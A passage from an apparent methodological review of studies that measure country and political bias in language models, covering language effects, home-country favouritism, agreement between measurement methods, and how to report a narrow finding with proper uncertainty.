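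Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the effect of language with that of the developer's country. They took 30 issues concerning China from American news and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese news. Four models wrote letters, reports, stories and other texts about them in English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the stance of each text. The table shows the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones:

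| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

Switching to Chinese moved the texts on China issues by an average of 34 points in China's favour. The gap between the Chinese and American models on these issues was 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese. Over all 60 issues, language mattered slightly more than the group of models, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between the two groups.

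Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. The claim about the United States holds for the Chinese models, but the two American models became more positive about US issues when prompted in Chinese. One reason may be that a text can support an issue without favouring the country. For example, the US issues include closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that praises this cooperation counts as supportive. A study of favourability should label the stance towards the country itself.

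### Whether models favour their makers' countries

The same table shows that two models per country can establish little about the effect of origin. On China issues in Chinese, the two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, differ by 24 points, which is as large as the gap between the American and Chinese averages. The models also differ in training data and size, and Lim and Röttger say that their findings about origin are only descriptive.

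"Favouring the home country" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model rates its own country's leader above all foreign leaders, or that it rates that leader higher than other models do. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and an OpenAI model rate six leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated France's Emmanuel Macron above China's Xi Jinping, but it rated Xi higher than the other three models did. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

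Some models give everyone high ratings, and a comparison between models has to allow for this. Here is an invented example:

| | Home leader | Average of foreign leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model being tested | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Models from other countries | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The model rates its home leader 1.0 higher than the other models do, but it also rates foreign leaders 0.3 higher. Its home advantage is the difference, 0.7, even though it rates its own leader below the foreign ones. DeepSeek also rated Vladimir Putin higher than the Western models did, so part of Xi's advantage may come from milder ratings of leaders whom Western sources criticise, rather than from a bias towards China. Comparing Xi's advantage with Putin's would help to separate these explanations.

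Chang and colleagues then tested whether favourability leads to agreement with false statements. They told DeepSeek and the OpenAI model how favourably to view a leader, from 1 to 5, and asked how much they agreed with two false claims about that leader, one flattering and one hostile. The flattering claim about Putin, for example, was that he rides bears. The more favourable the assigned view, the more both models agreed with the flattering claims. Agreement with the hostile claims usually fell, but in DeepSeek it hardly changed for Xi and Macron.

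The researchers assigned the views, so this result shows that the models can play a role consistently. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's own rating of Xi makes it accept falsehoods about him. Each leader had only one hostile claim, so the results for Xi and Macron may also be due to differences between the claims, and 500 repetitions can't rule that out. A better test would assign no view and use the same false claims for every leader, changing only the name. It should also record the exact model, since the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

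### What agreement between methods shows

Ratings, choices and essays may not be safe to combine into one score, even when they all favour the same country. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods agree, using general values such as security and benevolence rather than views of countries. It gave 35 models, 15 of them base models, the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote their own.

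Only 17 models produced enough usable data to compare ratings with choices. A typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For ten of the 17, the result passed every statistical check and held across the four sets of situations.

The researchers also ranked ten values by how strongly each format expressed them. For the typical model, the correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. With only ten values, a single model's correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The free-text rankings also depend on the scorer. The main scorer found no values in 47% of the answers, and no model had enough scored text to meet the researchers' standard.

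These results support the claim that some models, when they have to choose, tend to pick what they rate highly. They don't support the claim that the models' essays express the same values, or any claim about countries.

A low correlation can also come from noise. A method's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself, and a standard formula links it to the correlation between two methods:

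observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first method × reliability of second method)

If two methods have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their observed correlation will be only 0.63 even if they measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.43 would mean a true correlation of 0.68. Researchers should therefore repeat each method before concluding that they disagree.

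A high correlation between two methods can also mislead, because they may share a fault. If both give better scores to common names, both will rank France above Kyrgyzstan, even if neither measures favourability. Agreement is more convincing when the methods have different weaknesses.

What the methods agree about also matters. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to test eight models in English and Mandarin. The models rated 30 statements from a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, answered 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, and named role models for 222 nationalities.

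All three methods suggest that Mandarin moves the models in an authoritarian direction. Agreement with the authoritarian statements rose in all eight models. The gap between ratings of democratic and authoritarian leaders narrowed in six, and the share of political role models who were authoritarian rose in seven, from an average of 36% to 42%. The gap is more informative than the ratings of authoritarian leaders alone, because most models also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rating of authoritarian leaders rose from −0.09 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average for democratic leaders also rose, from 0.05 to 0.20.

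However, which models are the most pro-democratic depends on the method. One can rank the eight by how much higher they rate democratic leaders in English, or by how few of their political role models are authoritarian. The correlation between these rankings is only 0.26, and with eight models it would have to be about 0.74 to be significant. Ministral 8B is third in the first ranking and last in the second. High refusal rates also make the leader ratings of Claude and Grok less reliable. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of Mandarin than about which model to choose.

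The role-model question may not measure approval. Models often seem to take "role model" to mean a famous leader, and a country with a long history of dictatorship has few democratic leaders to name. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67% of the political figures the models named were authoritarian. Defining a role model as someone who benefits society reduced the number of authoritarian figures but didn't eliminate them.

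### No opinion, or one that depends on context

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's answers change, and some think it means there is no opinion to measure. Khan and colleagues gave five large models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the scale, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' human answers. The models ran at a temperature of zero, so random sampling can't explain much of the shift. If reversing a scale changes the answers more than the typical difference between countries, the researcher seems to be measuring the effect of the scale rather than an opinion.

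*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated poorly over time. Some people have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such "non-attitudes" don't predict behaviour or fit with related attitudes. Non-attitudes may also explain the answers of the base models whose survey responses were almost random once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the order of the options.

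The other view is that models have opinions that depend on the task. The best evidence is that the changes are systematic. When the task was a video script, Trhlik and colleagues found a shift towards the Global South in all five models, and pure noise wouldn't move five models in the same direction. The gap between North and South moved by an average of 1.9 places out of 15 on subjective questions, such as which country has cooler people, but only 0.4 on factual ones. People also speak differently in a job interview than among friends, and we still think they have opinions.

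On this view, a prompt with no task doesn't reveal the model's real opinion either. Trhlik and colleagues found that models reasoned about such prompts in a formal, hedged style, much as they did for school essays.

This evidence is limited because the main test left out the roughly 20% of trials in which the model's choice changed with the order of the options. Those are the trials in which the model is most likely to have no opinion. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the task changes the model's preference or its prediction of what the user wants.

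The two views make different predictions, so a researcher can test them. The test needs at least two tasks and two separate sets of wordings for each. Here are invented results for how often a model prefers Brazil to Canada:

| | News article, first set | News article, second set | Video script, first set | Video script, second set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stable opinion | 70% | 44% | 41% | 66% |
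| Opinion depends on the task | 70% | 68% | 42% | 44% |
| Same opinion in both tasks | 61% | 60% | 59% | 61% |

With only the first set of wordings, the top two rows would look almost identical. The second set shows that only the model in the middle row has a preference that reappears whenever the task is repeated. Even for one model, the first view can be right about some questions and the second about others. Changes caused by reversing a scale support the first view, while changes between tasks support the second only if they reappear with new wordings.

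### Reporting one finding

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before collecting data, because it is easy to find some format that gives a striking result. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of attitudes to housing, argues that researchers should report the rate of valid answers as a main result rather than in a footnote on data cleaning.

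Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a chat model favours Norway over Morocco. This is the record of the invented study:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim to test | The model sides with Norway more often than Morocco in trade disputes |
| Format | Free text of about 150 words, in English |
| Cases | 24 invented disputes, each with the countries in both roles |
| Wordings and samples | 5 wordings, 10 samples of each prompt, 2,400 answers in total |
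| Sides with Norway | 720 (30%) |
| Sides with Morocco | 480 (20%) |
| Takes neither side | 960 (40%) |
| Refuses | 240 (10%): 144 when Norway is the accused, 96 when Morocco is |
| Gap for each wording | 15, 12, 11, 8 and 4 points |
| Same disputes, invented countries | Gap of 1 point (95% interval −5 to 7) |
| Same disputes, in Arabic | Gap of 2 points (−6 to 10) |
| Same disputes, forced choice in English | Norway chosen 55% of the time, averaged over both orders |

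The overall gap is 10 points. Answers about the same dispute tend to be alike, so the researcher should calculate a gap for each of the 24 disputes and base the 95% interval on the spread of those gaps. If their standard deviation is 18 points, the margin of error is 2.07 × 18/√24, or 7.6 points, and the interval is about 2 to 18 points. Treating all 2,400 answers as independent would give an interval of about 7 to 13 points, which is too narrow. To narrow the interval, the researcher would need to add new disputes, because more samples of the same ones would barely help.

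The refusals add uncertainty. The model refused 48 more times when Norway was the accused. The gap would fall to 8 points if the model had answered those 48 times and always sided with Morocco, and it would disappear if the model had done so in all 240 refusals.

The data support a narrow claim: "In English free-text answers about 24 invented trade disputes, this version of the model sided with Norway in 30% of answers and Morocco in 20% (a gap of 10 points, 95% interval 2 to 18), took neither side in 40% and refused in 10%." The factual baseline is sound because each country behaves in the same ways across the swapped stories. The forced choices also point in the same direction. "The model favours Norway over Morocco" is too broad, because the study found no clear gap in Arabic and tested only one kind of dispute. "The model is biased against Moroccans" is wrong, because the study tested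 disputes between governments.
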